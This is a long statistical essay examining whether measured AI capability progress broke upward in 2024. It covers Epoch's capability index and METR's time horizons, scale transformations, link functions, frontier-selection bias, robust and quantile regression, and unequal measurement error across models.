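The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the initial assumption about that date. All these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact.

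The data do rule out some shapes. The power law could have bent either way, and the fit favoured an upward bend, so it gave no support to gradually slowing growth. However, the test of fit is weaker than Epoch's because it leaves out only individual results from within the fitted period, and a curve that predicts those well can still be wrong about results a year later.

The main analysis used only METR's newer dataset, which has few AI models from before the suspected break. Kwa replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four shapes still had similar scores, but none of them closely followed a kink now visible in the data. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, then fitted a line with one bend, which the original analysis had left out because of the computing time.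 The bend fell in early 2024. A method that weights statistical models by their predictions gave the bent line 64% of the weight and a straight line the rest, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

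## Whether the measuring scale creates the break

Whether a rate of progress is constant depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A monotonic transformation changes the scale but keeps all values in the same order. It preserves the ranking of models, but it can bend a straight line or straighten a bent one, so it can create or remove the kind of break that analysts are looking for.

### One steady rise on three scales

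Suppose ability, measured relative to the benchmark's difficulty, rises by exactly one unit a year, and a logistic link function with a slope of 1 converts it into a benchmark score.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in score | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 points | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
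| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout, and the odds in the right-hand column grow exponentially, but the percentage score's growth speeds up by half after the first year and slows down again in the last. Steady growth in the score can likewise correspond to uneven growth in ability. For a score to climb from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in successive years, ability has to rise by 1.35 units in the first year, 0.85 in each of the next two, and 1.35 in the last.

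If a new scale is a function f of the old scale y, the slope on the new scale is f′(y) times the slope on the old one. Changing the scale therefore multiplies the slope ratio by f′ at the later scores divided by f′ at the earlier ones. If only the zero or the unit changes, f′ is the same everywhere and the ratio stays the same, so Epoch's arbitrary choice of units for the ECI doesn't affect it. A curved f can change the ratio, because f′ then varies with the score.

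Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can change the size of a break. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon grew by 29 minutes a year between the first two models and by 348 minutes a year between the last two, which is 12 times as fast. When the same growth is measured in doublings, the rate rises from 2.1 to 3.2 a year, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

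### Is there a natural axis?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of the available scales is the right one. Comparing rates of progress requires an interval scale, on which a difference of one unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, from the score to the skill that the test measures, and from that skill to what people care about. The model with the higher score is probably better even if both links are loose, but they have to be almost exact to show how much better it is. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

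Measuring AI progress by the minutes added to the time horizon gives odd results. Lewis notes that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a single version update would count as a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress. On a log scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

He also suggests why the log scale gives more sensible results. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and psychologists who measure completion times find roughly the spread this would produce. Steady gains in ability would then make the time horizon grow exponentially. This is a good argument for using logarithms, but it doesn't establish that going from 1 minute to 2 is as large an advance as going from 8 hours to 16.

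With the ECI, the link function determines the spacing between models. Its shape matters little overall, since Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' plain ranks. He is more concerned that the ECI gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, which Epoch can only shift and stretch. If the true shapes differ, we can't tell from the data whether models improved faster or the newer tests spread them further apart.

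Neither way of avoiding this assumption gives a scale of capability. Allowing each benchmark any rising curve leaves only the order of the models. Selecting benchmarks that all have the same slope gives an interval scale, but that scale measures the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly.

### A distortion that both measures might share

The critique also offers an explanation for the 2024 break: designers build benchmarks that can distinguish between the current best models, so the tests change along with the models. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, and that this could introduce selection bias.

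Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If an index gives increasing weight to what the newest models do best, those models' scores will rise above the old trend even if general ability improves steadily. The number of tests of each kind affects this weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight in their index.

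Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so a given gain in ability raises their scores more. The newer slopes are about twice as steep if he turns off regularisation, a penalty in the fit that pulls the slopes towards zero. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, as one would expect from his explanation.

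He sees the same pattern in METR's task suite, where the one-step SWAA tasks give way to the longer HCAST tasks. The SWAA tasks make up about the first 25% of the total score, and progress picks up at about the point where models finish them. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply because every one of their many steps has to succeed. For example, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 36%. If both distortions are real, the ECI and the time horizon may agree about 2024 because they share a flaw.

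Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the ECI may have accounted for the difference correctly. Alternatively, the older ones may only look shallow because most of the tested models are recent and score close to the maximum on them.

The steeper slopes of new benchmarks also have too small an effect to explain the whole break. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope, so a steep benchmark inflates the gaps between models only if the estimate is too low. If new benchmarks are really twice as steep as old ones but the fit estimates that they are only 1.5 times as steep, gaps between models on the new benchmarks are too large by a factor of 2/1.5. Steady progress then appears to speed up by a factor of 1.33, which is less than the 1.85 Epoch found. This rough calculation leaves out the growing share of reasoning tests, which could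 add to the distortion.

The argument is also incomplete for time horizons. Making the success curve steeper around the 50% point doesn't move the horizon. If ability rises steadily, the trend would bend upward only if each doubling of human time added less difficulty for AI among long tasks than among short ones. That may be true, but sharper separation between models isn't evidence for it.

### Refitting the index

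A commenter on the essay proposed three ways to test such criticisms. Epoch could refit the ECI with other common link functions, or score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. It could also let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.

In his reply, the essay's author said he expects the speed-up to survive a different link function and to weaken only slightly if the index uses older benchmarks. He wouldn't treat that as proof of a real break, but if the speed-up disappeared under another link function, that would be much stronger evidence against a real break. He said that using fewer benchmarks adds noise, which could hide a real break. He also acknowledged that general capability may depend more on reasoning at higher levels, in which case an index should shift towards reasoning too.

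If a successful refit wouldn't count as evidence for the break, the critique applies to any measure of capability at any date, so it gives no particular reason to doubt the break in 2024.

Ho and colleagues have tried one other link function, a clipped line, in which the expected score rises linearly with ability from 0% to 100% and is flat beyond those limits. The clipped line fits the data about as well as the logistic curve.

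| Link function | R² | Mean squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 | −5,178 |
| Clipped line | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 | −5,159 |

The clipped line has the smaller error and the logistic curve has the better AIC and BIC, so the data give no clear reason to prefer either. But going from 95% to 99% takes about ten times as much ability as going from 50% to 54% on the logistic curve, and the same amount on the clipped line. The choice of link function can therefore change the estimated rate of progress even when both fit the scores equally well.

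The check compares only how well the two curves fit the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues don't report a breakpoint search using the abilities from the clipped line, so it is unclear whether the break would still be in April 2024 or whether the slope ratio would still be near 2. Both versions also use the same curve shape for every benchmark, which is the assumption challenged in the critique.

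In another test, they refit the model 100 times, dropping a different random selection of benchmarks each time. The overall slope stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. This is reassuring about the average pace, but again they don't report the slope ratio.

Epoch's fitted line bends at a score of about 129, where the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If progress was steady and the scale created the break, each point above 129 would have to represent only 54% as much capability as each point below it. A gradual change in the benchmarks could produce part of that difference, but it would have to be large and start at about that level.

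### How METR's choices move the time horizon

The time horizon has a more concrete unit than the ECI, but its values still depend on how METR fits the success curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in that fit. METR meant to choose the curve that made the observed results most likely, but its code also penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. This exaggerated the growth between them. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

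A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling. The horizon grew by 6.5 doublings from GPT-4's November 2023 version to Claude Opus 4.5, so the full cut would lengthen the average doubling time only from 116 to 122 days. The cut matters much more over a short window. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was 158 days, but it would be 205 if Opus 4.5's horizon were cut by the full 20% and o3's stayed the same. Poleg's later figure for the trend since 2023 is almost the same as METR's from before the correction, although new models had been added to the series in the meantime.

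The logistic curve itself can also distort horizon estimates. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, so the distortion can't explain a break in 2024.

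METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

The choice of curve affects the trend less than it affects the individual horizon values. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, refitted 18 models with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. This changed the doubling time from 121 to 130 days for the 50% horizon and from 121 to 111 days for the 80% horizon.

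These refits also allow a check on the shape of the trend. Isotonic regression lets the 50% and 80% horizons vary freely, unlike METR's two-parameter curve. The rates below come from the horizons Gulyas lists for four models.

| Period | Length | Doublings per year, 50% horizon | Doublings per year, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 392 days | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview | 156 days | 8.5 | 3.8 |
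| o1-preview to GPT-5.2 | 455 days | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Both columns show much faster growth after April 2024, so the logistic curve didn't create the speed-up. But the 50% horizon looks like a jump in 2024 followed by slower growth, while the 80% horizon looks like a lasting change of slope. Values for single models are noisy, so the exact rates are unreliable, but whether the break looks like a jump or a change of slope may depend on the success rate the analyst picks.

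### The choice of tasks

*METR time horizons now 10x year* says that the recent pace could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose. A few tasks can change a single model's result. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. METR traced almost all of the drop for Opus 4.6 to the machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

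Some errors in the tasks don't change the trend's growth rate. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as the best engineers, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. For the same reason, the horizon can be 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, as METR found, and still grow at a similar rate.

Errors in the estimated length of tasks bend the trend if they grow with task length. Most of the long tasks have only estimates, not human timings. METR credits its staff member Tom Cunningham with pointing out that it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if these estimates are systematically too high or too low. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true values, the error would account for one of the more than 14 doublings since GPT-2, but one of only 3.6 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6.

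METR calculates that 80% of its task-length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be those that METR overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon. The noise therefore weakens the case for a further acceleration in 2026 much more than the case for one in 2024.

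The time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, and found that a job's price didn't correlate with the models' success. METR would have expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work and can't explain the result.

### Claims that don't depend on the scale

A monotonic change of scale preserves the ranking of the models, the order of the records and the time between events. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days on any such version of the index, and a developer that reaches a given score six months after another is six months behind on all of them. These results can still change if the tests change, as GPT-6 Astra's different scores for mathematics and software show. Record dates also depend on when companies choose to release their models.

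A smooth change of scale also partly preserves a sudden change of pace. Scores just before and after the break are almost equal, so the change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same f′, and a doubling of the rate remains a doubling at that point. But records are months apart and scatter around the trend, so an analyst has to estimate each slope over a year or more, and f′ can change considerably over that range of scores. A join between two sets of tests is a more serious problem because it can put a sharp corner in the scale itself. The move from SWAA to HCAST is therefore a more likely source of a false break than the choice of link function.

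Slope ratios measured over years depend on the measuring scale, as do claims that one advance was larger than another. The choice of scale matters most when a decision depends on an exact ratio, as with Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would become 2.0 on a scale that gave recent points only about 5% more weight than earlier ones.

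## Which models are counted, and how robust regression treats outliers

Most published trend lines use only models that set a new record, and this choice can make the pace of progress appear to change. An analyst can fit a different set of models, or keep the record-setting ones and use a method that limits the influence of unusual scores.

### How a running maximum distorts the trend

A model joins the frontier series only if its measured score is a record, so models whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to get in. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 2.3 times the central estimate, and the full interval implies a standard error of about half a doubling. If two equally capable models had independent errors of that size, the higher estimate would be about 23% too high on average. With five such models, the highest estimate would be about 54% too high. The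 real bias is probably smaller, because all models take the same tasks and so share some of the error.

A constant bias raises the whole line without changing its slope. The slope changes if the bias grows, for example because companies release more models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) that the expected maximum rises with the number of models even if the distribution of their abilities stays the same. For a normal distribution, increasing the number of models from 50 to 100 raises the expected maximum from 2.25 to 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

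Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can also make progress look faster because the best available score stays flat between releases while developers keep improving their unreleased models. The public frontier is on average three months behind those models if releases come every six months, and two weeks behind if they come every month. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases would therefore add two and a half months of apparent progress, or about 3 ECI points at 14 points a year, even if the pace of research stayed the same.

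When only record-setting models are counted, an unusually high early score can exclude later models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the June version 121.9. A version of GPT-4 Turbo that Epoch dates to January 2024 missed the record by 0.2 points. If the March version had scored the same as the June one, GPT-4 Turbo would have set a record, and the frontier would have risen by 4.8 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, instead of 0.3. The March version's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so a score near 122 is possible, and much of the flat year after GPT-4 could be due to this one measurement.

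### Counting other models

Including every model avoids selecting models by their scores, but it makes the trend depend on which models Epoch chooses to test. The figures below use the same data, which include 50 models from 2023 and 58 from January to mid-August 2026.

| ECI score | 2023 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 126.2 | 162.5 | 36.3 |
| 90th percentile | 118.2 | 158.6 | 40.4 |
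| Median model | 104.4 | 152.1 | 47.7 |

The median score rose 11 points more than the best score. The difference probably comes more from which models were sampled than from AI progress. Many of the 2023 models are small models that anyone can download, such as LLaMA-7B, which scores 96, while the weakest 2026 model in the data scores 142.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the opposite pattern in a related series, the price of reaching a given benchmark score. The price fell faster on the frontier, which leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, than across all models. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the frontier and 3.8 across all models. The factors were 11.7 and 7.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4.7 and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The intervals for the frontier and for all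 models overlap. Gundlach and colleagues don't conclude that overall progress was slower, because they think developers of models off the frontier were probably aiming for other things, such as speed.

Epoch's version of the data with named releases doesn't require a model to set a record, so it includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out after Claude Fable 5 and scored about a point less. It also reduces the mixing of product tiers. OpenAI's standard models improved by 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while its more expensive tier improved by 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. The frontier series contains models from both tiers, so part of a gain can come from a company releasing a more expensive version.

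The daily maximum weights each record by the number of days it lasted. GPT-4 is one of 18 records from March 2023 to June 2026, but it accounts for 30% of the days. The daily series has over a thousand values but only 18 measurements, so a standard error that treats the days as independent observations would be far too small. Interpolating linearly between records removes the lag from infrequent releases, but nobody can calculate today's value until the next record arrives.

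A single company's models are more consistent with one another, but their trend depends heavily on when the company releases them. Google's best ECI score rose by 14.4 points a year from 1 March 2025 to 13 August 2026. Starting the period on 31 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowers the rate to 9.1 points a year. The same change lowers the industry-wide rate only from 13.6 to 13.0.

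Filtering models by name can be worse. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's 80% horizons, using only the 10 of 32 models with "gpt" in their names. This excludes o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, and leaves a gap of more than a year after GPT-4o, in the period when the trend may have changed.

METR selects which models to measure before any record is calculated. It measures public frontier models and may skip releases because its capacity is limited. According to a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, METR adds only models that it expects to push the frontier. An "all models" version of the METR trend would therefore still consist mostly of strong models.

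### Adding unreleased models

METR's analysis of Anthropic used models that the company hadn't released. Such models give earlier information about a change of pace, but they can also make the pace seem to change if the other models in the series are released ones.

One problem is that mixing training dates with release dates can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a company always releases its models three months after training them, and its scores rise by a steady 14 points a year. On a chart of release dates, an unreleased model plotted at the end of its training will be 3.5 points above the line. If the analyst puts the breakpoint a year before that date, the end-point formula for the slope ratio gives 1 + 3.5/14 = 1.25, an apparent acceleration of 25% with no change in the company's progress. The analyst can avoid this by using training dates for every model or release dates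 for every model.

Selection is harder to fix because a company may have trained many models that it never released, and outsiders usually learn only about recent ones. If the later part of the series includes the best internal models and the earlier part doesn't, the two slopes describe different groups of models. A fair comparison also needs the internal models from the baseline years, including the disappointing ones. Published research doesn't seem to have measured how much this matters.

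### Why the newest model pulls hardest

Leverage measures how strongly a point can pull an OLS line towards itself, and it depends only on the point's date:

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

A model's leverage is lowest near the average date and highest at the two ends. If the score of a model released at date t changes by δ, the slope changes by δ·(t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the average date. In a fit to the 13 records that reasoning models set through June 2026, one extra point for Claude Fable 5, the newest, would raise the slope by 0.22 points a year. One extra point for GPT-5, near the middle, would lower it by 0.02. The model under debate usually has one of the highest leverages, and there are no later scores yet to check it against. By November 2026 newer models were at the recent end of the trend, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report in which Claude Fable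 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index.

The oldest model can matter even more. In Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models, GPT-4 comes almost a year before the other nine records and has a leverage of 0.68 out of a maximum of 1. Replacing its score with that of GPT-4's June version would raise the slope from 6.4 to 8.3 points a year.

### Methods that limit the pull

Least absolute deviations (LAD) minimises the sum of the absolute residuals, Σ|r|, instead of the sum of squares. A residual of 6 then counts 6 times as much as a residual of 1, instead of 36 times as much. If the line is flat, LAD gives the median of the scores, just as OLS gives the mean. Moving a point further above the fitted line doesn't change the line.

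Huber's estimator is a compromise. It chooses a threshold k and gives each residual the cost

- r²/2 if |r| ≤ k
- k·|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k

The method treats small residuals as OLS does and large ones as LAD does. The line can be fitted by repeated weighted least squares, in which a point has a weight of 1 if its residual r is within the threshold k, and k/|r| otherwise. A common choice for k is 1.345 times the estimated standard deviation of the errors, which loses about 5% of OLS's efficiency when the errors are normal.

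LAD and Huber's estimator limit the effect of a large residual but not of an extreme date, so a few high scores at the end of the series can still pull the fitted line up until their residuals are small.

The Theil–Sen estimator works differently. It calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median:

b = median of (yⱼ − yᵢ)/(tⱼ − tᵢ) over all pairs i < j

OLS takes a weighted mean of the same pairwise slopes, with weights (tⱼ − tᵢ)², so the pairs furthest apart in time count most. *Estimation of the regression slope by means of Gini's cograduation index* (2014) traces the version that uses their median to Theil, and to Sen, who derived it from rank correlation and allowed for repeated dates.

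An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For OLS, a single bad point is enough. *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions* (2026) gives the breakdown point of Theil–Sen as about 29%. Theil–Sen takes the median slope over all pairs of points, so it can break down once half the pairs include a bad point. If a share ε of the points is bad, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain only good points, and this falls to one half when ε is 1 − √½, or about 29%.

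Siegel's repeated median takes the median slope from each point to all the others, then the median of those medians. It has a breakdown point of 50%, according to *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which uses both estimators to compare language models' judgements with educational outcomes. The repeated median gives more protection against outliers, but *TSLiNGAM* (2023) notes that it is less efficient, so it needs more data for the same precision.

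### An outlier that turns out to be a jump

Suppose six scores, at t = 0 to 5, lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2, and the next three, at t = 6 to 8, are each 6 points above that line. The table shows the slope each method gives after seven scores and after nine.

| Method | Seven scores | Nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| Huber, k = 1 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| LAD | 2.00 | 2.86 to 3.00 |
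| Theil–Sen | 2.00 | 2.375 |
| Repeated median | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After seven scores there are 21 pairs. The 15 pairs among the first six scores all have a slope of 2, so the median is 2. After nine scores there are 36 pairs, of which 18 have a slope of 2 and 18 are steeper. The median is halfway between 2 and the smallest of the steeper slopes, 2.75. One high score in seven is 14% of the data and three in nine is 33%, just past the breakdown point.

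Least absolute deviations (LAD) regression does no better than ordinary least squares (OLS) after nine scores, because the three high scores are all at the end. LAD gives a range of answers because many different lines tie for the smallest total absolute error.

Apart from the jump, the underlying rate is 2 throughout. Any higher slope therefore misrepresents a lasting jump as a faster rate of progress, and even Theil–Sen does this to some extent. The repeated median is more resistant, but a fifth high score would raise its slope to 2.6.

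After seven scores, a fluke looks the same in the data as the first sign of a real jump, so any given method fits the same slope in both cases. An unchanged robust slope is therefore not evidence against a jump. When Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend, a robust line would have barely moved, whether the score was a fluke or the start of an acceleration.

### What Theil–Sen does to Epoch's two trends

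For the 13 reasoning records, Theil–Sen gives a slope of 14.8 points a year and OLS gives 14.2. For the 10 non-reasoning records, Theil–Sen gives 10.8 and OLS gives 6.4. The reasoning slope is therefore 2.2 times the non-reasoning slope under OLS, but 1.4 times under Theil–Sen.

Almost all of the difference comes from GPT-4. The other nine records rose fairly evenly within a single year, and 36 of the 45 pairs involve only those nine. The Theil–Sen slope therefore reflects that one fast year and is largely unaffected by the flat year before it.

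If GPT-4 was an outlier, the robust estimate of 10.8 points a year better describes ordinary progress without reasoning. If the best models really did stop improving for a year, the OLS estimate is better because it includes the flat period. The choice of estimator can't settle which is true, but the large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust the claim that reasoning models improve more than twice as fast as other models. The estimate of 14 or 15 points a year for reasoning models is much more reliable.

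### Quantile regression instead of records

Quantile regression fits a line with a chosen share τ of models below it. It minimises the pinball loss, which multiplies each model's vertical distance from the line by τ if the model is above the line and by 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5, this is equivalent to least absolute deviations (LAD) regression. With τ = 0.98, a point above the line adds 49 times as much to the loss as a point equally far below it, so the line rises until only about 2% of the models are above it.

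Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed version with τ = 0.98 on thousands of publicly downloadable models. They mostly relate benchmark scores to training compute, using an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. They avoid maxima because of outliers such as a small Llama derivative with "Benchmaxx" in its name, which scored 48% on hard mathematics problems when the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other developers usually reproduce a real advance, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked answers.

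Their method can also test for change over time. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. If the old curve still held, about 2% should. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that. On mathematics, too many newer models were above the curve, which suggests that the frontier had moved at a given amount of compute. A test like this could detect a jump without relying on any single record.

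Quantile regression is harder to apply to the leading models because there are so few of them. With 58 models, as in Epoch's 2026 data, only about one should fall above the 98% line, so the estimate is almost as sensitive to a single outlier as a maximum would be. A 90% line would leave about six models above it. Any quantile also depends on which weaker models are in the sample, so testing more small models would lower the quantile even if the best models kept improving.

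Published uses of robust or quantile regression on AI trends seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest example, and they include release dates in only one of their models. Epoch and METR fit their main trend lines with OLS, as Gundlach and colleagues do for their price trends.

### Fitting the baseline first

Robust methods are most useful for estimating the old trend. The analyst fits a line to the earlier models, keeps it fixed, and checks the residuals of later models. In the nine-score example, the later models have residuals of 6, 6 and 6, which suggests a level shift. Residuals of 6, 0 and 0 would suggest a lone outlier, and residuals of 6, 12 and 18 would suggest a slope change. Refitting Theil–Sen to all nine scores would hide part of the jump by shrinking the residuals to 4.1, 3.8 and 3.4.

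A Theil–Sen line through the six ECI records set by reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.6 points a year. The next seven records, up to Claude Fable 5, lie between 2.1 points below the extended line and 1.4 points above it. GPT-6 Astra's rounded score of 166 is about 0.4 points above it. The six earlier records were up to 2.1 points from the line, so none of the later models stands out from the trend.

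The residuals drift upwards, from −2.1 for GPT-5 Pro to +0.3 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 Pro was an unusually weak record, and the later models have mostly returned to the fixed baseline trend. An analyst who started at GPT-5 Pro would find growth of 18 points a year and might report this return as an acceleration.

This procedure still requires the analyst to choose a baseline period before seeing the later scores. It also handles only one change at a time, because Theil–Sen doesn't extend easily to equations with several terms, such as a slope and a break. *An Innovative Algorithm For Robust, Interactive, Piecewise-Linear Data Exploration* (2025) adapts Theil–Sen to fit lines with several segments to short, noisy series with outliers and regime changes. The paper describes this as early work.

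## Unequal measurement error across models

Robust regression gives a score less influence when it lies far from the fitted line. A poorly measured score may also warrant less influence, wherever it lies. OLS assumes that the error variance is the same for every observation, but in benchmark data it differs greatly from one score to another, a condition called heteroscedasticity.

In Epoch AI's extended ECI table, the interval for GPT-3.5 is 18 points wide, from 104.3 to 122.2, and o3's is 5 points, from 143.9 to 148.9. The three records before GPT-3.5 are even less certain, with intervals of 27 to 33 points, more than the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The intervals widen again among the newest models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the interval is 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5.

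Time horizons grow exponentially, so it is useful to measure an interval's width by the number of doublings between its ends. The first three rows below use METR's original tasks, and the last two use its newer ones.

| Model | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67 to 271 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 |
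| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 |

Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6, but its measurement isn't necessarily better. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The interval comes from resampling those tasks, so it can't reflect how the model would do on longer ones.

### Why the oldest and newest models have the largest errors

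Old models have few benchmark results, and some of the early record-setters may have only four. Outsiders can't run the missing benchmarks on the first three record-setters, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, because their developers never released the models.

New models are tested on many tasks, but few of those tasks are hard for them. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and according to METR none takes over 30. If a model has an even chance on each of five independent tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of √(0.25/5), or 22 percentage points. With 50 such tasks it would be 7 points. There are no data beyond the longest tasks to lower the fitted success curve, so a few lucky successes can greatly raise the estimated time horizon. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore extends 3 hours below the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes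 and more than 15 hours above it.

In *Time horizon limitations*, METR (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction and says it has grown as models reach the end of the task suite. The post's author, who co-wrote the original paper, has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Some evidence suggests that the intervals are about right for older models. When METR re-estimated 14 models on its changed suite, most of the new values fell within the old intervals, but this is a lenient test because the two suites share many tasks.

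### What unequal errors do to a trend

If each model's error averages zero, the OLS slope is still right on average. The error may not average zero for the oldest models. GPT-3.5's interval extends 14 points below its score and less than 4 above it, so its error is unlikely to be symmetric. An average error that is larger at one end of the series biases the slope.

OLS is inefficient even when the measurement errors average zero. It gives a score that could be off by 15 points the same weight as one that could be off by 2, so its slope estimate varies more than necessary.

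The usual standard error is also wrong, because it uses the same typical residual for every model. In Epoch's hinge fit, with the date of the bend fixed, this residual is about 3.1 points. Treating the published ranges as 90% intervals gives standard errors of 5 to 10 points for the records from 2021 and 2022, and 1 to 2 points for those since December 2024. The usual standard error therefore makes the early slope look much more certain than it is.

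This is how a change in variance can pass for a change in slope. A handful of badly measured scores can easily produce a slope far from the true one, and a test that assumes a smaller error will call the difference real. Epoch's slopes before and after April 2024 differ by 7.1 points a year. That is 3.2 standard errors by the usual formula, but 2.4 if the standard error comes from the models' own intervals. (Both figures ignore the search for the best date, which makes the evidence look stronger.)

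In a frontier series, the upward bias of record scores also grows with the measurement error. If the standard error is half a doubling, as METR's interval implies for GPT-5, the best score among five equally capable models is biased upward by about 0.6 doublings. If the standard error is almost a whole doubling, as for Claude Opus 4.6, the bias is 1.1 doublings. That increase in measurement error would raise the trend by half a doubling even if the models had not improved.

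### Weighting scores by their precision

Weighted least squares (WLS) gives each squared residual its own weight:

minimise Σ wᵢ·rᵢ², with wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²

Here rᵢ is a model's residual and σᵢ is the standard error of its score. If the errors are roughly normal, σᵢ is proportional to the width of the interval. GPT-3.5 then has (5.0/17.9)², or about one-thirteenth, of o3's weight. GPT-4 has about the same weight as GPT-3.5 in the extended table. The six records before April 2024 together have less than half of o3's weight.

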